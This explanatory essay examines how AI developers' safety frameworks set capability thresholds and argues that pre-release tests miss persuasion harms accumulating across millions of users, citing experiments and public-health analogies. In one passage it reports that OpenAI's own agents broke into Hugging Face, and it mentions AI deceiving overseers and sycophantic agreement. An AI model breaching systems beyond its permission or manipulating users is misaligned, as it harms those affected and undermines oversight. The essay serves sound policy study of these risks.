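# Capability thresholds for single AI models and persuasion harms that build up across deployment

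## How capability thresholds work and how they treat persuasion

A capability threshold is a level of ability that an AI developer sets in advance. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. The thresholds matter most just before a release. Under a rule known as the pre-deployment gate, the developer tests the model and releases it only if it stays below the thresholds or has adequate safeguards.

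In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that all the leading developers signed, and that the evaluation group METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. The main companies commonly list cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research as risks, but they disagree about persuasion.

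The concern about persuasion is that AI systems could change what people believe or choose in harmful ways. One argument holds that testing a single model before release is a poor way to address this risk, because most of the harm would come from small influences on millions of users and would depend on how a company designs and distributes its product. Judging this argument requires knowing what pre-release tests do and which harms their designers had in mind.

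### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. The threat model covers who would use the model, for what, and what stands in their way today. OpenAI then derives a threshold from this, worded as something the model could help a person do or could do by itself. A model reaches the lower of two grades, "High", if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

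Every covered model then goes through automated evaluations, each with a score, set beforehand, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The testers want to measure peak capability, the most a model can do when people try hard to draw out its abilities. They therefore give it advantages that a determined attacker would also look for: the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available "scaffolds" (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release.

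When a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each one to a safeguard, and check that the safeguard works. For example, the model might refuse dangerous requests, monitors might catch abusive accounts, or the company might give access only to users it trusts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

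Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels". It also sets alert thresholds slightly below them, so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before Google releases it outside the company. A safety case is a written argument that the model's safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

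Anthropic has loosened the link between threshold and release. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says plainly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It now accounts for risk mainly through a report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model.

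Capability thresholds work well for biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this across five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release of the agent, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Peak capability is the right thing to measure because one successful user could be enough for a catastrophe, even if nearly everyone else uses the model for harmless purposes. Would-be attackers often lack expertise. Testers can check whether a model provides it, and a model that reliably withholds it removes at least that source of help. Society would also have little chance to correct the outcome afterwards. For the worst agents, OpenAI expects few available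 defences and possibly millions of deaths.

Even here the thresholds rest on judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose to put misuse thresholds on a common scale by estimating expected harm for each route of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The additional harm due to AI is the difference between this product with and without AI, added up across the routes. Anterola and colleagues could give rough values for the terms for cyberattacks, but they judged the public evidence on biology too thin to support a number. The gate suits biological weapons because of how the risk is structured, though nobody has yet measured that risk well.

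### What persuasion harm means

Persuasion harm is damage caused by changed beliefs or choices. For example, a person might accept a false claim about a vaccine, or vote or spend money differently because of misleading content. When a study measures them, the term also covers false beliefs that a chatbot reinforces and induced reliance, which is relying on a system's advice more than it deserves. Accumulated persuasion harm is harm that is small per person or per conversation and becomes large only when summed over people or time.

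Persuasion is not harmful in itself. A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory has changed a belief, presumably for the better. An experiment can show how far opinions moved, but deciding whether the change did harm requires a further argument about truth, consent or consequences.

Studies of persuasion use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely answers vary within a group. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the SD of their answers is 25 points. A message that raises the average by 5 points then has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The same 5 points would be 0.5 SD in a group whose answers had an SD of 10. Using SDs makes studies comparable, but it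 doesn't measure whether a shift is important.

### How OpenAI came to track persuasion and then stopped

OpenAI's first framework, a "beta" published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast, but that a model could make everything up to its own level of persuasiveness almost free to produce. The company defined four levels by comparing models with human persuaders, and based release decisions on the level that remained after safeguards.

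| Level | Persuasive power of the model's content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About that of a low-quality article | Release allowed |
| Medium | About that of typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or of a conversation with a random person | Release allowed |
| High | About that of a "country-wide change agent" | No release; further development allowed |
| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No release and no further development |

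OpenAI already considered scale when it explained these levels. It compared the medium level's effect on politics and marketing to that of hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. But the levels themselves described only how persuasive the content was. OpenAI could release a model that wrote as persuasively as an op-ed columnist regardless of whether a thousand or a hundred million people would use it. The high level was also hard to test for, because it is unclear what experiment would show that a text has the force of a country-wide change agent.

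Version 2, of April 15, 2025, dropped the category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, paraphrased from OpenAI:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
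4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once when the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A chatbot might move its users' beliefs by a small fraction of a standard deviation each month without anyone feeling a severe harm at any one moment. While the drift continues, the company could change the product and other people could argue back, so the harm can be remedied, at least in principle. As long as it can be, the risk fails the last criterion however large the total shift becomes, because a slow harm can pass only if it is irremediable. OpenAI relied on this when it decided to track AI self-improvement, which it called "potentially irremediable". One could argue that persuasion also qualifies because a country cannot easily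 rerun an election, but OpenAI does not discuss this argument.

The definition of severe harm also excludes some persuasion harms, because it measures harm in casualties and financial losses. Mistaken beliefs among millions of people, or lower public trust in institutions, would count only after they had led to mass casualties or enormous losses, and by then it would be difficult to trace the cause to one model.

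Such a screen is sensible because a gate is most valuable where a mistake cannot be corrected after release. If a harm builds slowly and the developer can correct it, the developer can reasonably release first and respond later. But this works only if somebody measures the harm and has a reason to act on the result, and the criterion by itself does not ensure either.

OpenAI's own explanation is much shorter. It says that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not go through the five criteria, so the reasoning above about slow harms is an inference from their wording. OpenAI also did not argue that persuasion builds up over many users, or that tests before release could not detect it. Its examples of societal solutions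 were its work on C2PA, a technical standard for labelling where media come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such labels help against fabricated images and recordings, but do little for a person who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now relies on three measures in place of the threshold: its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. These are real restrictions, but none sets a level of persuasion at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its new "research categories", which cover capabilities, including nuclear and radiological risks, that don't meet its criteria for tracking but that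 it still studies with the aim of tracking them. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". The headline goes somewhat further than OpenAI's text, which moves the subject to other policies without ranking its importance.

A year later, on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out capability tiers, with descriptions and examples, for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI adds that manipulation risks may be best addressed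 by measures such as post-deployment monitoring, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

This is the closest OpenAI has come to saying that the gate is the wrong tool for persuasion. But its example is the influence operation, in which an outside group uses the model in a coordinated campaign. Monitoring for that means finding the accounts responsible. That is a different task from checking whether ordinary users, whom nobody is targeting, have come to believe something false after months of conversation, and OpenAI does not describe how it would check this.

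### Google's exploratory level and Anthropic's silence

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework (September 22, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 (April 17, 2026). A model reaches this level if it has enough manipulative capability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It labels the level exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially.

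Parts of Google's wording fit slow influence better than OpenAI's criteria do. Google refers to interactions in the plural, covers behaviour as well as belief, and does not require the harm to be sudden. But the effect must be substantial, which seems to exclude a tiny shift repeated across a large population. Google also classes the level as misuse, which concerns people who use the model's abilities to do harm. A product that gradually misleads its users because of how its maker trained it involves no such person. Google has a lower tier for harms that are significant without being severe. So far it applies that tier to weapons, AI research and loss of human control, but manipulation has only the higher tier.

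Google refers to the "lower velocity" of harm scenarios involving manipulation, and to the viability of social defences against large-scale misuse. It does so when explaining how tightly the field should guard a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the model and that a thief could copy. Google treats slowness as a reason against security measures that would greatly hamper innovation, but not as a reason to go without a threshold or testing for manipulation. Version 3.1 recommends the same security level for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Slowness can disqualify a risk from tracking at OpenAI, but at Google it affects only how tightly the weights should be protected.

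Anthropic has no persuasion threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. The policy mentions manipulation in connection with AI systems that might deceive the people overseeing them or sabotage their work, but it doesn't mention persuasion of the public. Anthropic explains that the policy is for catastrophic risks and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns", but it gives no argument about persuasion in particular. Its notion of catastrophe includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could in principle cover manipulation on a very large scale, but the policy sets no threshold for this.

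### Revisions up to December 2026

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the last still has no persuasion threshold. A larger change is pending at OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was reworking its Preparedness Framework. The work follows an incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical grade for cybersecurity.

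OpenAI's next steps show how much it matters whether a risk is a tracked category. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing, which took computing power equal to roughly a fifth of the amount being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first of the company's models to reach that grade, and tied its release to stronger safeguards. Under the same framework, a finding that Astra was extraordinarily persuasive would have triggered none of these measures, because the framework has no threshold for persuasion.

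OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework when it made that decision, and it appears to have published no replacement by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI set out plans for monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and the security of its research systems, without mentioning persuasion.

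## The argument from accumulated exposure

OpenAI did not explain in detail why a capability threshold would be the wrong tool for persuasion. A fuller argument exists, but its parts come from several fields, and some of the writers behind it had other risks in mind. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Very many people use AI chatbots, and some of their conversations bear on what they believe or choose.
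2. A typical conversation changes a person only slightly.
3. These slight changes add up over people, over time, or both, and the total can be large enough to do serious harm.
4. The total depends heavily on reach, product design and distribution, all of which a company can change without training a more capable model.
5. A pre-deployment gate tests the peak capability of one model. It does not limit how many people use the product, how often they meet persuasive content, or which way that content pushes them.

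Therefore a model can pass the gate and still contribute to serious accumulated persuasion harm.

This conclusion is fairly modest, since it means only that capability thresholds are not enough. A stronger version holds that persuasion thresholds are close to useless and that post-deployment monitoring should replace them. Its defenders would also have to show that differences in persuasive ability between models matter little compared with differences in reach and design, or that no test before release can measure the differences in ability. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from keeping its own threshold.

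### Where the premises come from

A technology can do harm even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called for a "structural" perspective on such risks, one that looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people act. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one disputed account, this helped to cause the war. In such situations, changing the behaviour of a single person or company may do little to change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what started the slide.

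Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote mainly about nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict and competition. Extending their idea to chatbots is natural, since a user who cannot get one persuasive model can easily switch to another. But the idea also counts against relying on a single company's monitoring, because that company can correct only its own product. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended shared norms and institutions.

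The fourth premise draws most on *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Its main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may read as an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

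Their essay supports the argument about persuasion less than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it sets aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. They also want to keep testing models by attacking them, as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do, and one ability they would test for is holding a persuasive political conversation over a long period. A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that blanket rules either way don't help.

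Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how the parts of a product around a model change what users get. A system prompt, a safety filter, a database and a user's saved preferences each alter the output, and their effects can amplify, dampen or cancel one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the process ends with a formal report. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this outcome. Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models, a proposal that again fits the modest conclusion better than the strong one.

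Several works from 2026 come closer to the whole argument. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, coin the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and reasonable, yet over many sessions the assistant may confirm the same story until the person finds it hard to consider another. An evaluator who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample therefore cannot conclude that the system is safe for sustained use. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) criticizes single-session tests for the same reason, and adds that families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance and withdrawal, and rarely a single catastrophic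 reply.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) apply the idea to whole populations in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They argue that a 1% bias in each interaction towards telling users what they want to hear would measurably reduce the supply of accurate information, because people use these systems billions of times a day. This is the third premise in its plainest form, but they offer no measurement or model to support it.

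### Rose's prevention paradox

The observation that small risks can do more damage in total than large ones comes from public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, illustrated it with figures on Down's syndrome:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Cases per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
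| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

A mother aged 40 to 44 faced almost nineteen times the risk of a mother under 30. But mothers under 30 had half of the affected babies, because there were so many more of them. Mothers of 40 and over had only 13%, so a programme aimed at them would have missed most cases.

Rose contrasted two ways of preventing disease. A "high-risk" strategy is to find and treat the people in most danger, while a "population" strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little. The second can achieve more in total but gives each participant only a small benefit, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg across a whole population would cut the deaths due to blood pressure by about 30%, though most individuals would notice no difference. A capability threshold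 resembles the high-risk strategy because it singles out the exceptional model. Removing a slight bias from a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use would be a population strategy.

Rose's pattern has to be checked separately for each risk. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a population for 29 years and found that the pattern holds for dementia, where most cases arise among people at normal risk. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that when many cases arise inside a high-risk group, targeting that group can be more efficient. Persuasion harm could follow either pattern. A slight drift in political opinion would be spread over many users, whereas delusions that a chatbot reinforces might be concentrated in a few vulnerable people who use it for hours a day. In the second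 case, better protection for those people would help more than a small change for everyone.

Rose also noticed that a cause is hardest to find when everybody is exposed to it. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, comparing people with and without lung cancer would suggest that the disease was genetic, because only inherited differences would separate the two groups. Chatbots may come to present the same problem if nearly everyone uses assistants with similar training. Comparing users would then show who is most easily influenced, but not how much the assistants had influenced everyone.

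### The arithmetic

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test:

net shift = N × q × e × b

- N is reach, the number of people who use the product in a given period.
- q is the share of those users who are exposed to content that pushes a particular belief or choice.
- e is the average change per exposed person. It can be the probability that a person changes their mind, or an average movement in standard deviations.
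- b is the net share of influence that pushes one way. If 60% of the influence pushes towards a view and 40% pushes away from it, b is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If all of it pushes the same way, b is 1.

The following numbers are invented. They compare a small campaign that uses a very persuasive model with a mass product that rarely influences anyone.

| | Small campaign | Mass product |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | 500,000,000 |
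| q | 100% | 0.5% |
| e (probability of changing one's mind) | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Changed minds | 200 | 12,500 |

The campaign's model is forty times as persuasive, but the mass product reaches 2,500 times as many people, so the mass product changes about 62 times as many minds. A threshold that blocked the release of every model with an e above 0.05 would stop the campaign's model but allow the mass product's.

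When e is in standard deviations, the result still has to be converted into changed decisions, because a small average shift changes the decisions only of people who were close to the threshold between no and yes. If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone above the middle votes yes, an average shift of 0.02 SD towards yes would turn about 0.8% of people from no to yes. If the threshold were two standard deviations above the middle, the same shift would turn only about 0.1%. The harm therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold as well as on how far the average moves.

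Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand did a similar calculation for social media, studying how Facebook links affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

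False stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged were more persuasive per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, far fewer than the unflagged stories. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report by a research centre on infectious disease, gives an estimated drop in the intention to be vaccinated of 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user from unflagged stories and 0.05 points from flagged ones, a 46-fold difference. One newspaper headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

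This is good evidence that reach can outweigh persuasiveness by a wide margin, and that a filter for the worst content can miss most of the influence. It is weaker evidence about the size of the total effect, because the study estimated intentions, not vaccinations. Weighting each link by its views also assumes that a reader's tenth headline has as much effect as the first. The argument about chatbots depends on the same assumption.

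### What a limit on e achieves

A gate limits e but not N, q or b. A company could double its users, add a news feature that brings politics into more conversations, or change a system prompt so that answers lean in one direction. Each change would raise the total without requiring a model with greater peak capability.

Even the limit on e is looser than it looks, because testers measure peak capability, whereas the formula uses the average effect on real users. The average is normally well below the peak, so a company can raise it a long way without going near the threshold. More post-training to make a model agreeable might do this. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that OpenAI's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular purpose.

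But the total still depends on e. Doubling e in the invented mass product would double the number of changed minds to 25,000, just as doubling the users would. A large audience also makes each improvement in persuasion matter more. Raising e by one percentage point would add 10 changed minds in the small campaign and 25,000 in the mass product. So premises 1 to 4 do not imply that persuasive ability is unimportant. If anything, the companies with the most users have the strongest reason to measure it.

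This also suggests a way to repair the gate. A developer could set a limit on e multiplied by expected reach, so that a product for 500 million people would have to meet a stricter standard than one for a thousand. The formula that Anterola and colleagues proposed for misuse already accounts for scale in this way. But reach keeps changing after release, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation as the product grew.

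Tests before release can also cover more than e. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends the methods Google used for its Gemini 3 Pro model, separates a model's efficacy (how far it changes beliefs and behaviour) from its propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques). Propensity helps determine q, because a model that rarely uses these techniques exposes few people to them. The fifth premise is therefore true of gates as companies usually write them, but it is not a fixed limit on testing.

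The formula also has a gap, because it counts only the people who use the product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "personal" exposure, when someone chooses to use an AI tool, from "ambient" exposure, when AI systems select what people see or help institutions make decisions about them. A person who never opens a chatbot may still read a news feed that an AI system put together, and counting users would miss that influence.

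### When small effects fail to add up

Multiplying the four terms gives a correct total only if influences are independent, lasting and equally strong each time. Real influences may violate these conditions in at least four ways.

**Opposite influences cancel.** If b is 0.2 in the invented mass product, 7,500 people move one way and 5,000 the other, for a net shift of 2,500. An opinion poll would show only the net shift, but 12,500 people have changed their minds. The net shift is what matters for the result of a referendum, but the total matters for medical or financial decisions, since one person who refuses a needed treatment does not make up for another who takes a useless one. The distinction is especially important for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, because a chatbot that strengthened everyone's existing opinion could drive the two sides further apart without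 changing the national average.

**Repeated exposure may have less and less effect.** Suppose that one conversation has a probability of 0.005 of changing someone's mind, and that a person has a hundred such conversations. Simple addition gives 50%. If each conversation is an independent chance, the figure is about 39%, because addition keeps counting people who have already changed their minds. If each conversation instead has half the effect of the one before, the total never exceeds 1%, however many conversations the person has. The case for accumulation over time looks strong if the chances are independent and very weak if the effect halves each time, and only experiments with repeated exposure can distinguish between the two.

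**Effects fade.** If a chatbot moves a user's opinion by 0.02 SD each month and nothing fades, the shift reaches 0.24 SD after a year and keeps growing. If half of the accumulated effect disappears every month, the shift levels off at 0.04 SD. If a tenth disappears, it levels off at 0.2 SD. In general, the shift approaches e ÷ (1 − r), where e is the effect of each dose and r is the share that survives from one dose to the next. Steady use of a product can therefore keep opinions shifted without pushing them ever further. The shift might still matter on election day, but it would largely disappear if the company fixed the product.

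People correct one another. A user who picks up a false belief may lose it after talking to a friend, reading a newspaper or asking the chatbot again. Li and colleagues note that a later response can undo an earlier mistake. Correction is weaker when the same chatbot has also influenced the friend and the journalist. It therefore probably works better against a quirk of one chatbot than against a bias that most chatbots share.

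Cancellation limits accumulation across people as much as accumulation over time, but weaker effects from repeated exposure, fading and later correction mainly limit accumulation over time. Even if effects stop growing after the first conversation and fade within weeks, a hundred million people who each had one conversation just before a vote could still change its result, provided the influence leaned clearly one way. It is therefore useful to separate the two versions of the third premise, because an experiment that finds no build-up within individuals counts against the first version but not the second.

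### When the total exceeds the sum

Accumulated effects can also exceed the sum of the direct effects, most commonly because people pass on their new beliefs. If each person whose mind is changed changes k others on average, the total is the direct effect multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − k). With k at 0.5, the hypothetical 12,500 becomes 25,000. As k approaches 1, the total given by the formula grows without limit, though in practice it can't exceed the number of people available to convince. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

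Persuasion can also build up in a second way, within one user's conversations. A person's next question partly reflects the chatbot's last answer, which may itself reflect what the person said before. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could strengthen this loop more than a social media feed does, for four reasons: they write new content, while a feed mostly ranks existing posts; they interpret what users tell them about their fears and goals; some of them remember earlier sessions; and people consult the same assistant about many parts of life. They present this as a hypothesis, not a measured effect. The social media research they draw on also found that such loops do not always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them.

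Tipping points are a third possibility. In a majority vote, a shift in opinion has almost no effect until it is large enough to overcome the margin between the two sides, and then it changes the result. The effect therefore depends on where people are persuaded. If the 12,500 people who changed their minds were spread over fifty countries, they would probably not change any result, but in one close district they could decide who governs.

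*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies this idea to existential catastrophe. Under its "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together may change the climate irreversibly. In a scenario set in 2040, manipulation by AI assistants has already destroyed much of people's trust when cyberattacks black out three continents, and the lack of trust makes it harder to restore order.

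This goes well beyond the argument about persuasion, which needs only many similar influences, not a chain of different disasters. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a path is conceivable but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh's more practical contribution is to propose two kinds of oversight that would work side by side. Under this proposal, central control over the most advanced systems would address decisive risks, while many bodies would monitor different sectors for accumulative risks and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system.

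Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with early warning signals and critical thresholds. This is a fair argument for the value of monitoring, but it does not show that monitoring would work. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need methods for telling when accumulated disruptions have become dangerous. Li and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a lonely person uses a chatbot heavily, the chatbot may have caused the loneliness, the loneliness may have caused the use, or both.

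### Premises that need evidence

The argument is valid as a piece of reasoning, but most of its premises are empirical. Each makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong:

| Premise | What has to be true | What would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per exposure (e) | Ordinary conversations change beliefs or choices, even when nobody has told the model to persuade | Effects appear only under instructions to persuade |
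| Build-up within a person | Later exposures add to earlier ones, and a useful part of the effect lasts | Effects fade between conversations or stop growing after the first few |
| Reach and exposure (N and q) | Many users discuss contested beliefs or important choices | Very few conversations touch on such subjects |
| Direction (b) | Influences share a direction, or harm people whichever way they point | Influences cancel out and leave nobody worse off |
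| Product design | Changes to the product alter e, q or b while peak capability stays the same | Influence in real use closely follows peak capability |
| Harm | People end up with less accurate beliefs or worse choices | People end up better informed on balance |
| Blindness of the gate | Affordable tests before release fail to predict the influence | Such tests predict it well |

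## Single-conversation experiments on what makes AI persuasive

The best evidence on e, the average effect per exposed person, comes from controlled experiments. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot that argues for a position, give the others a neutral task or nothing, and compare the two groups' opinions. The source of the effect matters for capability thresholds because a developer can measure persuasive power once, before release, if it belongs to the model. If it depends on how a company trains, instructs and presents the model, it can grow after the test.

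### Size, training, instructions and personal data

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested these possibilities separately in three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and found that a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on average.

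| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, with the same post-training | +1.8 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a bare instruction to persuade | +2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | +0.4 |
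| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used in its first large training run. To isolate the effect of size, they gave open models of different sizes identical post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and the larger models were more persuasive. Among commercial models, which each company had post-trained in its own way, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Grok-3 had the highest estimated training computation in the study and moved opinions by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 with about a twelfth of that computation. The older version of GPT-4o was about the same size as the newer one but moved opinions by 8.6 points. On the study's trend line, a developer would need roughly a hundred times more computation to match the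 gain between those two versions.

Post-training aimed at persuasion had the largest effect of the methods the researchers applied themselves, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. The successful method used a second model, called a reward model, which the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. In open models this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not significantly increase persuasiveness.

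The next factor was the instructions given to the model. A model told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies that psychologists regard well did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, and no method of using it added more than a point. This counts against the common fear that chatbots persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to the individual. However, the models had at most the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party. The experiments did not test an assistant with a memory of months of conversations, which has much more information about the person.

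### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among commercial models. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded better, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

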